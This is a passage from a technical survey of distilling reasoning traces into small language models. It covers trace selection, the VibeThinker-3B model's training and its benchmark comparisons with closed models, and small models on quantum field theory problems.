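Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran a comparison on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems such as sorting words, closing brackets and tracking objects that people swap. They chose tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students, so the students had something to learn. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This time, distillation consistently improved the students on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size (14 billion versus 72 billion parameters) and on 10 when the teachers differed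 in trace length.

The smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks, as the capacity gap predicts. They did better with short traces on only 2 of the 10 tasks. With teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family, the effect appeared on one of five tasks.

The stronger teacher won most clearly where it solved many more problems. On the bracket task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training problems and the 14-billion-parameter one solved 49. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 points. When both sets of students trained only on the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.3 points. The averages over all 15 tasks and four student sizes separate the amount of data from its quality:

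| Teacher | All problems it solved | Only problems both solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| 72B | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| 32B, short traces | 68.1% | 64.9% |
| 32B, long traces | 69.1% | 66.1% |

On the shared problems, students learned slightly more from the smaller teacher, which agrees with Li and colleagues, but also slightly more from long traces, which disagrees with them. Both differences are only a little over a point, and most of the results come from single runs on about 100 test questions per task.

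The capacity gap is therefore real but small, and a stronger teacher's extra data can outweigh it, so there is little reason to search for a weak teacher when a much stronger one is available. The evidence that long traces are bad for small models is even weaker, because it comes mainly from students that would have done better without the training. But BIG-Bench Hard is much easier than competition mathematics, so Kajitsuka and colleagues don't show that a very small model can learn to solve AIME problems from long traces.

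A teacher model's own test scores do not reliably predict how well its students will perform. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, compared three teachers. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a test based on Indian engineering entrance exams. Yet QwQ's students outscored R1's by 2.6 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. They also did better than the students of the third teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model, so the best teacher was the middle one in size.

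### One teacher with reasoning on and off

Li and colleagues used different models to write long and short traces, so the teachers may have differed in ability as well as style. *Scale or Reason?*, which first appeared in 2025 under the title *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, avoids this problem by using a single teacher in its main experiment. That teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered 1.3 million general prompts both with and without a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes were then trained either on the plain answers, which is ordinary fine-tuning, or on the traces and answers together. Three language models graded their answers on 18 benchmarks. The table gives the average mathematics scores.

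| Student | Open-ended, ordinary | Open-ended, traces | Multiple choice, ordinary | Multiple choice, traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| 1.5B | 24.1% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| 3B | 39.9% | 55.4% | 60.3% | 70.9% |
| 7B | 45.0% | 66.3% | 63.9% | 85.7% |
| 14B | 53.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% | 90.9% |

Here traces helped at every size. On open-ended problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored almost 20 points higher with traces than without, while Li and colleagues' student of that size scored 7 points lower with long traces than with short ones. The results probably differ partly because the new students had about 240 times as many examples. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, two small models' competitive programming scores first fell as the models trained on more traces, then rose steadily. A few thousand traces may disrupt a model's existing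 way of solving problems without being enough to teach it a new one.

At equal model size, training on reasoning traces works clearly better than training on plain answers, but it takes more compute because traces are 5 to 20 times as long. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If traces are 10 times as long, training a 3-billion-parameter model on them takes about four times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on plain answers (3 × 10 against 7 × 1). Someone with a fixed amount of compute could therefore train a larger model on plain answers instead.

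*Scale or Reason?* found that training a larger model the ordinary way was usually a more efficient use of compute than training a smaller one on reasoning traces. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student with ordinary training matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, using a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student with ordinary training did about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces, using 1.6 times less training compute.

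Training on reasoning traces became worth the compute on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters upwards. The paper puts these students on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no alternative both uses less compute and is at least as accurate. It is less consistent about training compute, since it also states that no student trained on traces matched ordinary training at equal training compute. The experiment can't really settle this for the larger students, because the best ordinary student reached only 53.6% on open-ended mathematics. The trace-trained students that scored 66.3% and 74.7% could be compared only with a curve extrapolated from smaller models.

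Training on traces also raised multiple-choice scores, by 22 points in mathematics for the 7-billion-parameter student. But the 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, which beat the ordinarily trained 14-billion-parameter student on open-ended mathematics by 55.4% to 53.6%, lost to it on multiple choice by 70.9% to 76.2%. A larger model can probably often recognise the right option with little working. Students trained on traces write at length even on multiple choice, where their outputs were 10 to 15 times as long as those of ordinarily trained students, compared with about 7 times as long on open-ended tasks.

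*Scale or Reason?* concludes that the answer format matters more than the subject. It found the same contrast in law, programming and physics, using one multiple-choice and one open-ended test for each. But the tests in these pairs differ in more than format. In programming, for example, the open-ended task was to summarise C code, which is different work from answering exam questions.

Smaller students also wasted more of what they wrote. Traces that led to wrong answers were about twice as long as those that led to right ones at 0.5 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as long at 14 billion. Many of the smaller students' traces restated the problem or followed dead ends. Stopping traces early didn't help, because the loss in accuracy cancelled out the benefit of shorter traces.

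Mixing the two kinds of data also helped here. Student models that trained on ordinary answers first, and on traces for only the last quarter of the data, got most of the benefit on open-ended mathematics. When the two kinds were shuffled together and traces made up a quarter to a half of the data, students improved in mathematics and still wrote short answers. Mixing can therefore save computing power, even if Li and colleagues' own gains came from making fewer updates.

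### Choosing traces by their probabilities

Fine-tuning on traces reinforces even tokens that the teacher gave a low probability and the student already overrates. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, try to avoid this by choosing traces according to what both models think of each sentence. They measure a sentence's probability under a model as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n tokens:

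P(sentence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a sentence has three tokens. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the sentence scores 0.76, their geometric mean. If the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.22. The student has something to learn from a sentence like this, which scores high with the teacher and low with the student. The team used the teacher to generate several answers to each question and favoured those with many such sentences.

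The idea came from studying already distilled models, whose right answers contained sentences of this kind more often than their wrong ones. That is only a correlation, but a direct test supported the idea. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on 50,000 mathematics traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 76.1% on AIME 2025 with randomly chosen traces and 79.2% with selected ones. Selection helped about as much as doubling the number of random traces, which gave 78.9%. In a smaller experiment with mixed subjects, selection made almost no difference in science, where the score on GPQA Diamond went from 65.5% to 65.7%.

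Unlike on-policy distillation, the method needs the teacher's probabilities only for text the teacher wrote. Yan and colleagues note that many closed models' services provide these probabilities. The teacher and student also don't have to divide text into tokens the same way.

The team also varied the sampling temperature, a setting that determines how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a higher temperature, the teacher's traces were more varied and harder to imitate, and the training loss stayed higher. But the student trained on them scored 76.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 71.9% when trained on low-temperature traces. Training on low-temperature traces first and high-temperature ones afterwards produced the best score, 81.3%.

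The full recipe combined selection with this order. In the last stage, the student began an answer and the teacher finished it. Each score is an average over 64 attempts per question.

| Stage of training | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 47.4% | 62.5% |
| After low-temperature traces | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| After high-temperature traces | 83.0% | 67.6% |
| After the teacher's continuations | 83.3% | 68.4% |

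The finished model, DASD-4B-Thinking, learned from 448,000 examples. It scored 10 points higher on AIME 2025 than Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, and matched it on GPQA Diamond. The improvement was smaller over Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size and generation, which had already scored 81.3% and 65.8% on the two tests. Ordinary distillation also accounts for much of the rise from 47.4%, since training on 50,000 random low-temperature traces was enough to reach 71.9%.

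These results do not fit well with the view that training text should stay close to what the student would write. The most useful sentences were ones to which the student assigned a low probability, and it learned more from the harder traces. But this student had 4 billion parameters and was already good at mathematics, so the same approach might not work for the much weaker models that Li and colleagues had in mind.

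### Failed steps

A long trace may be poor training material for a small model because it includes steps on lines of reasoning that the teacher later abandons. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) call these "failed steps" in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*. They trained three small models on 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces that contained failed steps and, separately, on 10,000 that didn't. The traces without failed steps generally led to higher scores and shorter answers, both in mathematics and on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The problems in the two sets may also have differed in difficulty, since R1 presumably abandons fewer lines of reasoning on easy problems.

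Discarding every trace with a failed step would lose a lot of data, so Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions to train another model to rewrite those traces. A rewritten trace received no reward if a language model judge still found a failed step in it. Otherwise, the reward was higher if the student model could easily predict the new text, and if it predicted the same answer from that text as from the original. Student models trained on the resulting data did better in mathematics than those trained on raw traces, and substantially better in other subjects.

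Rewriting leaves the teacher unchanged, which avoids a risk reported in *TeacherGRPO* (2026). In that paper's preliminary experiments, changing the teacher to bring its output closer to the student's quickly damaged the teacher's reasoning.

Cutting traces short can work surprisingly well. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) reports that students trained on only the first half of each trace's tokens kept about 91% of full-trace performance on mathematics tasks. Students trained on only the second half did much worse. Much of a trace therefore seems to add little to what a student learns, even if the teacher needed it to find the answer.

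### Where students store the habit

Students can also learn to imitate a reasoning model's style without solving more problems. Li and colleagues found that the tokens most affected by long traces were mainly markers of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for this imitation in the students' parameters.

They made a series of teachers by blending a reasoning model with a chat model that gives short answers:

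θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_R + λ × θ_I

Here θ_R and θ_I are the parameters of the reasoning model and the chat model. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blended teacher at some point stops writing traces almost entirely. The team used three such pairs, six values of λ and three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. To compare what different students had learned, they trained a small correction to each layer, made up of 16 directions, instead of changing all of a student's parameters.

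Students whose teachers still wrote traces shared 5 to 8 of these directions. Removing the shared part cut words like "wait" to 0.2–10% of their former rate, and the students went back to short, complete solutions. Adding it at double strength to a student trained on short answers brought the words back, but that student rarely finished a solution. However, the location is not very precise, since in five of the nine combinations of teacher pair and student, removing the shared part was not clearly more effective than removing the strongest parts of the correction.

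The accuracy results support Kajitsuka and colleagues' objection. The students scored lower than before training in 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher pair, student and λ, and none of the edits raised average accuracy above its starting level. Gudibande and colleagues found much the same in 2023 with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. But Kim and colleagues had only 1,000 to 2,300 training problems per teacher pair, and the chat model could solve all of them with a short answer, so the long traces showed the students how to deliberate over problems that didn't require it.

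### Size as a limit

The minimum size at which a model can learn from long traces varies between experiments. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used about 5,400 examples, it was between 3 and 7 billion parameters. When *Scale or Reason?* used 300,000 mathematics prompts, it was between 0.5 and 1.5 billion. With 1.3 million general prompts, even the smallest model did better in mathematics with traces than without. The models and tests also differed, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for this large shift, but model size alone can't explain it.

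Very small models can also learn long reasoning of a narrow kind. On BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic task, the score of Kajitsuka and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 27% to 83% after training on long traces. A model's earlier training matters too. Li and colleagues found that long traces disadvantaged a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size.

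Larger students still learn more from the same data. Yan and colleagues chose 105,000 low-temperature traces for their 4-billion-parameter student and also trained a 30-billion-parameter student on them. The larger student scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 and 72.3% on GPQA Diamond, leading by 12.7 and 4.6 points, though part of that lead probably existed before distillation. The remaining stages of training then brought the smaller student to within 3.4 points of the larger one's AIME score, but only to within 3.9 points of its GPQA Diamond score.

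Size also affects how useful long reasoning is once a model is trained. *Not All Bits Are Equal* compared ways to use a limited amount of memory. For models smaller than about 4 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, using memory for more parameters improved accuracy more than using it for longer answers. Longer answers helped more for larger models.

In competition mathematics, the main effect of a model's small size is that it needs more and better training, at least down to a few billion parameters. In science, better reasoning traces have done much less to make up for small size. None of these experiments shows how well a small model can do on research-level problems, and all of them used open models as teachers.

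## VibeThinker-3B: a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics

Li and colleagues found that students with 3 billion parameters learned less from long traces than from short ones. In June 2026, a team at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model of that size trained on long traces and then by reinforcement learning. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 94.3% of the problems on AIME 2026, and lists 95.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These results make the model one of the strongest cases for the view that a small model can match closed frontier models at competition mathematics.

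WeiboAI's Hugging Face page, *VibeThinker-3B*, lists the model at 6.19 GB, which is small enough to fit on an ordinary graphics card. The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for programming, and kept its standard design. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* calls that design the least surprising part of the model. The team's own contribution is the post-training, meaning all training after pre-training. It hasn't disclosed what this cost, but post-training the model's predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, cost about $7,800.

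### Teacher traces and fine-tuning

The team began with existing problems that had reliable answers or, in programming, reliable tests, and rewrote them into new ones, for example by combining concepts or changing the constraints. The new problems had no official answers, so strong teacher models solved each one several times and the team took the most common answer as correct. But if the teachers usually make the same mistake on a problem, the team will treat the wrong answer as correct, and a later check for correctness will keep the traces that lead to it.

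For each problem, the team kept several traces that reached the answer in different ways. A geometry problem might have one solution using coordinates and another using similar triangles. The varied traces were meant to prepare the student for reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions the student sometimes finds on its own. The team also removed repetitive text, badly posed questions, traces with wrong answers, and anything that shared strings of words with the tests.

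Xu and colleagues don't name the teacher models. When a user asked why the model identified itself as DeepSeek, the team's Hugging Face account, WeiboAI, replied that some of the mathematics traces came from public internet data of mixed origin. A DeepSeek model therefore probably wrote some of those traces. In another reply, WeiboAI said that all the sources were public datasets that the team had filtered and extended. It gave no date for releasing the data.

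In the first stage of fine-tuning, the student made five passes over all the data, which covered mathematics, programming, science, general conversation and following instructions. In the second, it made two passes over a harder selection, which included only traces of at least 5,000 tokens on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. Yan and colleagues also moved from easier to harder material.

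During both stages, the team saved copies of the student, called checkpoints, and tested how many problems each could solve at least once in several attempts. This measure can favour a different checkpoint than pass@1 does. Suppose two checkpoints try ten problems eight times each. One solves six problems every time and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% on both measures. The other solves nine problems, each in four of its eight attempts, so its pass@1 is 45% but it solves 90% of the problems at least once.

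The team would choose the second copy, because reinforcement learning can make its occasional successes more frequent. The team selected the best copy for each subject this way, then merged these copies by combining their parameters, much as Kim and colleagues blended two models to make their teacher models.

### Reinforcement learning on problems the model solves half the time

As with R1, the model then made a group of attempts at each problem, and an automatic check rewarded the right ones. The team gave more weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

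w(q) = exp( −γ × D(p(q) ‖ 0.5) )

Here p(q) is the share of attempts at problem q that were correct, D measures how far that share is from one half, and γ is a positive constant. Xu and colleagues don't give a formula for D or a value for γ, but from the notation, D appears to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of right and wrong attempts and an even split. The table below uses γ = 1 and assumes 16 attempts per problem, scored relative to their group as in R1's training. The last two columns show the sum of the absolute values of the 16 scores, a rough measure of how much a problem influences training.

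| Right attempts out of 16 | Weight | Score of a right attempt, weighted | Total influence, unweighted | Total influence, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

R1's method already gives more influence to problems of middling difficulty. A problem that the model solves in half its attempts has about twice as much influence as one that it solves once in 16. The weight strengthens this tendency, raising the ratio to more than three, and a larger γ would raise it further. This may be useful, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for VibeThinker-3B's high scores.

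The team trained the model on mathematics first, then programming, then science. Before each phase, they removed problems that the model always or never solved. They allowed up to about 64,000 tokens per attempt from the start. Starting with a low limit and raising it in steps had worked better for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in the larger model a low limit cut off good reasoning and led to a tendency to stop too early that never fully went away.

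Once the model had become accurate at mathematics, the team added a phase to shorten its answers. It adjusted the rewards for right answers according to their length:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + 0.2 × (sᵢ − s̄) / max |sⱼ − s̄|, with sᵢ = 1 / length of answer i

Here s̄ is the average of s over the right answers in the group, and the maximum is also taken over those answers. If three right answers have lengths of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The total stays at 3, and even the longest right answer gets far more than the 0 given to a wrong one. The reward therefore encourages brevity but creates little incentive to risk a mistake. The model's answers are still long, and WeiboAI advises allowing 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for very hard problems.

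### Self-distillation and instruction training

Training on one subject after another can damage what a model learned earlier. To limit this, the team saved a copy of the model after each of the mathematics, programming and science phases, then fine-tuned a single student on correct solutions from all three copies. This is also distillation, but the teachers are earlier versions of the same model.

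The team selected correct solutions by the student's average negative log-probability per token, which is also the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. A score of 0.2 means the student typically gave each token a probability of about 0.82, so it has little to learn from the solution. At 0.9, the typical probability is about 0.41, so the student has more to learn. The team preferred solutions with medium to high scores and dropped the most extreme ones, which often contained formatting errors or other noise. Yan and colleagues' method of selecting traces uses a similar idea.

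The last training stage was reinforcement learning on instructions. Programs checked explicit requirements, such as the format or the number of items in a list, and other models graded open-ended answers. The final model scored 93.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model meets explicit requirements, so training in long reasoning doesn't seem to have harmed this ability.

It is impossible to tell how much each stage contributed. Xu and colleagues give scores only for the finished model, and Raschka notes that they don't report controlled ablations (comparison runs that leave out or change one part of the training) for every stage. Even separating the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning would be difficult, because the model learned first from other models' traces, then by reinforcement learning, and then from traces produced by that reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues'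 4-billion-parameter model reached 83.3% on AIME 2025 by distillation alone, compared with 91.4% for VibeThinker-3B. Distillation could therefore account for most of the result, but the two models started from different base models.

### Scores against closed models

The table shows VibeThinker-3B's pass@1 scores next to those that Xu and colleagues list for other models. VibeThinker-3B's scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem on AIME and HMMT, and 16 on the other two tests.

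| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3% | 89.3% | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| *Closed models* | | | | |
| GPT-5 | – | 88.3% | 76.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 97.5% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.3% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| *Large open models* | | | | |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 93.3% | 95.4% | 81.8% | 87.6% |
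| GLM-5 (744B) | 95.8% | 97.9% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| *Small open models* | | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.2% | 76.7% | 61.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.0% | 73.8% | 48.7% | 76.2% |

The AIME 2026 comparison is the most favorable to VibeThinker-3B but the least informative, because the test is close to saturated. Xu and colleagues list scores on it for nine large models, all between 89.8% and 95.8%, a range of less than two problems. VibeThinker-3B's lead of 2.6 points over Gemini 3 Pro is also well within the margin of error, which is about 5 points either way if Gemini answered each problem four times.

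IMO-AnswerBench provides better evidence, because it has 400 problems and none of the models scores above 84%. VibeThinker-3B was level with GPT-5, 2.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.7 behind Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 14.5 points higher than gpt-oss-20b, which has about seven times as many parameters, and almost 28 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B, which is closer to it in size.

VibeThinker-3B is much further behind the four closed models in science than in mathematics. It trailed them by 15.5 to 21.7 points on GPQA Diamond, and the gap to Gemini 3 Pro amounts to about 43 of the 198 questions. It made 2.3 times as many errors as Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as many on the three mathematics tests. However, it made 4.3 times as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro on HMMT, compared with 3.7 times as many on GPQA Diamond. The HMMT ratio is unreliable because the scores are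 so close to the maximum.

VibeThinker-3B also trailed closed frontier models by less time in mathematics than in science. It reached GPT-5's level on HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench about ten months after GPT-5 came out. On GPQA Diamond, it was still below the 75.7% that DeepSeek had listed for OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, almost a year and a half earlier.

### Problems with the comparison

Xu and colleagues tested their own model but took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so the test conditions varied. On IMO-AnswerBench, they use Luong and colleagues' scores for o3 and Grok 4, but they list GPT-5 at 76.0%, while Luong and colleagues measured 65.6%. The higher score is for GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, which may explain the difference, and the graders may have differed too. The gap between these two GPT-5 scores is larger than the gap between VibeThinker-3B's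 score and Gemini 3 Pro's. Depending on which GPT-5 score one uses, VibeThinker-3B could be level with GPT-5 or well ahead of it.

The team also lists 81.9% on GPQA Diamond for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, which is almost certainly a mistake. That score would put it slightly above a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. Microsoft reports about 69% on GPQA Diamond and 81.9% on Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, so the team probably copied the number from the wrong column. The correct figure would make VibeThinker-3B look better in science relative to other small models.

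The choice of comparison models matters more than either of these figures. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so neither was the best closed model by June 2026. Xu and colleagues included newer closed models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in a separate programming comparison but not in their mathematics tables. The newest closed model in those tables, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus from April 2026, beat VibeThinker-3B by 7.4 points on both HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench. "Near-parity" therefore fairly describes how VibeThinker-3B compares with closed models from the second half of 2025, except Gemini 3 Pro, but overstates how it compares with those available when it was released.

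All the contests in the table took place before the team released its model. The base model dates from 2024, so its pre-training can't have included the problems from AIME 2026 or HMMT 2025, but the later training data could have. The team's filter detects shared strings of words, so it catches copied problems but can miss reworded ones.

### Choosing among 32 attempts

Xu and colleagues also report higher scores that depend on test-time scaling, with a method they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model attempts each problem 32 times. From each attempt, it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends, and then tries to confirm or refute each claim. The attempt gets a reliability score:

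r = (number of confirmed claims / 5)⁵

The fifth power makes the score fall quickly. An attempt scores 1 if all five claims are confirmed, 0.33 if four are, and 0.08 if three are. The method adds up the scores of all attempts that gave the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Suppose 18 of the 32 attempts give the answer 210, but the model can confirm only three of the five claims in each. Their total is 18 × 0.078, or 1.4. Another ten attempts give 204. The model confirms all five claims in six of these and four claims in the rest, for a total of 6 + 4 × 0.33, or 7.3. The last four attempts give four different answers, each of which can score at most 1. The method chooses 204, although a simple majority vote would choose 210.

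The weakness is that the model checks its own work. If it doesn't detect the mistake behind 210 and confirms all five claims in those 18 attempts, their total rises to 18 and the wrong answer gets the highest score.

| Test | One attempt | With 32 attempts and claim checks | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 49% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 57% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 80.6% | 18% |
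| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 72.9% | 9% |

The method removed about half the errors on the two contests but only a tenth of those in science. Repeated attempts help when a model can find the right answer but sometimes makes mistakes. If it lacks a fact the question requires, it tends to fail on every attempt, and checking its claims won't identify the right answer either.

Xu and colleagues don't report the score for a plain majority vote among the same 32 attempts. Majority voting alone raised R1's score on AIME 2024 by 7 points, so the claim checks may have contributed only part of the improvement. The team also unfairly compares the higher scores with other models' pass@1 scores when it places the model in the "top cluster" on competition mathematics.

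Using many attempts also gives up much of the advantage of a small model. VibeThinker-3B uses all 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while R1 uses 37 billion. If the traces are equally long, 32 attempts by VibeThinker-3B take about 2.6 times as much computation as one attempt by R1, even without the claim checks. The small model still needs far less memory.

### Thirty-two new programming problems

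To test the model on unfamiliar problems, the team used eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026 on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each contest has four problems. The model made four separate attempts at each problem, each time writing a Python program that had to pass all of LeetCode's hidden tests the first time. Of its 128 attempts, 123 passed (96.1%). The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* states that training had ended before the contests, but Xu and colleagues describe the contests only as recent and unseen.

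Of the 13 other models compared, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 127, Gemini 3 Flash 124, GPT-5.2 122 and Claude Opus 4.6 111. But the 128 attempts cover only 32 problems, so each problem is worth about 3 percentage points. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, in which seven of the other models also failed exactly four of 16 attempts. The most likely explanation is that this contest had one very hard problem that VibeThinker-3B never solved. If so, its position between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 is largely due to chance, since it failed only one other attempt.

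The lower part of the ranking is odd. GLM-5, which beat VibeThinker-3B on all three mathematics tests, passed only 98 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed fewer times than OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini. The other models' results seem to come from LeetCode's public ranking of language models, and their settings may not have suited long reasoning. The test is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new contest problems rather than just recall memorised ones, but weak evidence that it programs better than Claude Opus 4.6, particularly as the Weibo team didn't train it to use tools or work as a programming agent.

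### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the model's mathematics and science results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that reasoning about problems with checkable answers relies on a limited set of operations, such as searching for a solution, checking conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can use the same operations on many problems, so they may fit into a few billion parameters. Knowledge of the world consists of a huge number of separate facts and concepts, and a model needs parameters to store each of them. On this view, training can give a small model the reasoning of a large one but not its knowledge.

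The paper's evidence is the model's own scores, which are high in mathematics and programming but much lower on GPQA Diamond. Its scores for other models fit this pattern fairly well. On IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B beat several open models with more than 200 billion parameters, including MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points. On GPQA Diamond, every open model with 120 billion parameters or more scored above 80%, and no smaller one did once the figure for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is corrected. The Qwen3 family showed a similar tendency.

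Parameter count can't fully explain VibeThinker-3B's low science score. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond and also beat gpt-oss-20b. Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 78.8%, while GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion, scored 75.0%. Pre-training quality evidently matters a great deal too. VibeThinker-3B started from an older base model that Alibaba had specialised for programming, which is a poor foundation for questions about chemistry and biology. A newer general base model of the same size might have closed part of the gap.

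GPQA Diamond is also an imperfect test of the hypothesis because its questions require reasoning as well as knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam would be a better test because it requires more specialised facts, but Xu and colleagues don't report a score on it. A direct test would train models of several sizes on the same data and compare how quickly their scores on reasoning tests and knowledge tests rise with size. Results from a single 3-billion-parameter model can show that a model of this size can be strong at competition mathematics, but not how much knowledge it could store as well.

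The hypothesis also implies that the model should do well on other reasoning problems that require few facts. One user tested this on 80 logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic set, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house and owns which pet. The puzzles were small, with grids of three by three or four by four. The user reported on a WeiboAI discussion page that the model solved 54 on the first try and could have reached at most 85% with several chances to fix the format of its answers. Its results were about the same as those of a compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model that VibeThinker-3B beats by 28 points on IMO-AnswerBench.

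This was an informal test, and some of the failures were in formatting. But logic puzzles have checkable answers and require almost no outside knowledge, so the model should have done much better if the hypothesis were correct. It may have learned methods specific to contest mathematics and programming, which made up most of its training, rather than a general ability to reason.

VibeThinker-3B's scores don't show how well it does on harder mathematics. The official model card, reproduced in TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B*, suggests testing it on AMO-Bench, a set of problems harder than those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Xu and colleagues give no score on it. AIME, HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench also check only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with an incomplete argument.

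By December 2026, another small model had done well on a test that requires full proofs, not just numerical answers. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese company ModelBest, has 15 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion per token. It scored 123 out of 126 in an AI test based on the final of China's 2026 national mathematical olympiad, according to Sina's *奥数双金牌级推理落地，端侧 AI 成本曲线再下探* (2026). That earned an official gold-medal rating. The model had already reached the gold-medal threshold in a test based on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

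## Small models on quantum field theory and scientific programming

Graduate science problems involve more background knowledge and longer derivations than contest problems. Two studies from April 2026 tested small reasoning models on such problems, one in quantum field theory and the other in scientific programming. Both included models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, but not VibeThinker-3B.

### What a problem in quantum field theory asks

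Quantum field theory describes elementary particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose the theory for *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* because its textbook calculations are tedious but don't require special software.

One of their easy problems concerns a field Φ whose lowest-energy state breaks a symmetry. Theory predicts that this produces a massless particle, and a constant F measures how strongly the particle is tied to the symmetry's conserved current. The problem gives the formula for the current and asks for the number C in F = C × v, where v sets the size of the field in its lowest-energy state. It also states how to write the field:

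Φ = (v + h + iπ) / √2

Here h and π are small fluctuations, and π is the massless particle. The problem leaves only the algebra to the solver, who substitutes this expression into the current and keeps only the terms with a single fluctuation. The terms in h cancel, leaving v times the derivative of π, so C = 1.

Hard problems include much less guidance. In one, a symmetry called SU(N) breaks completely in matter with a constant charge density. The solver must find how many of the resulting massless waves have energy proportional to their momentum, and how many have energy proportional to its square. The problem doesn't state the counting rule, and the answer must work for any list of N charges, including lists with repeated values. For charges of 1, 1 and −2, for example, there are four waves of the first type and two of the second.

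### How the team made and checked the problems

The model gives its answer as a short Python function. A program runs this function and a reference solution on the same inputs, usually five sets, and accepts the answer if the outputs differ by no more than one millionth. This avoids having to judge whether two differently written formulas are equivalent.

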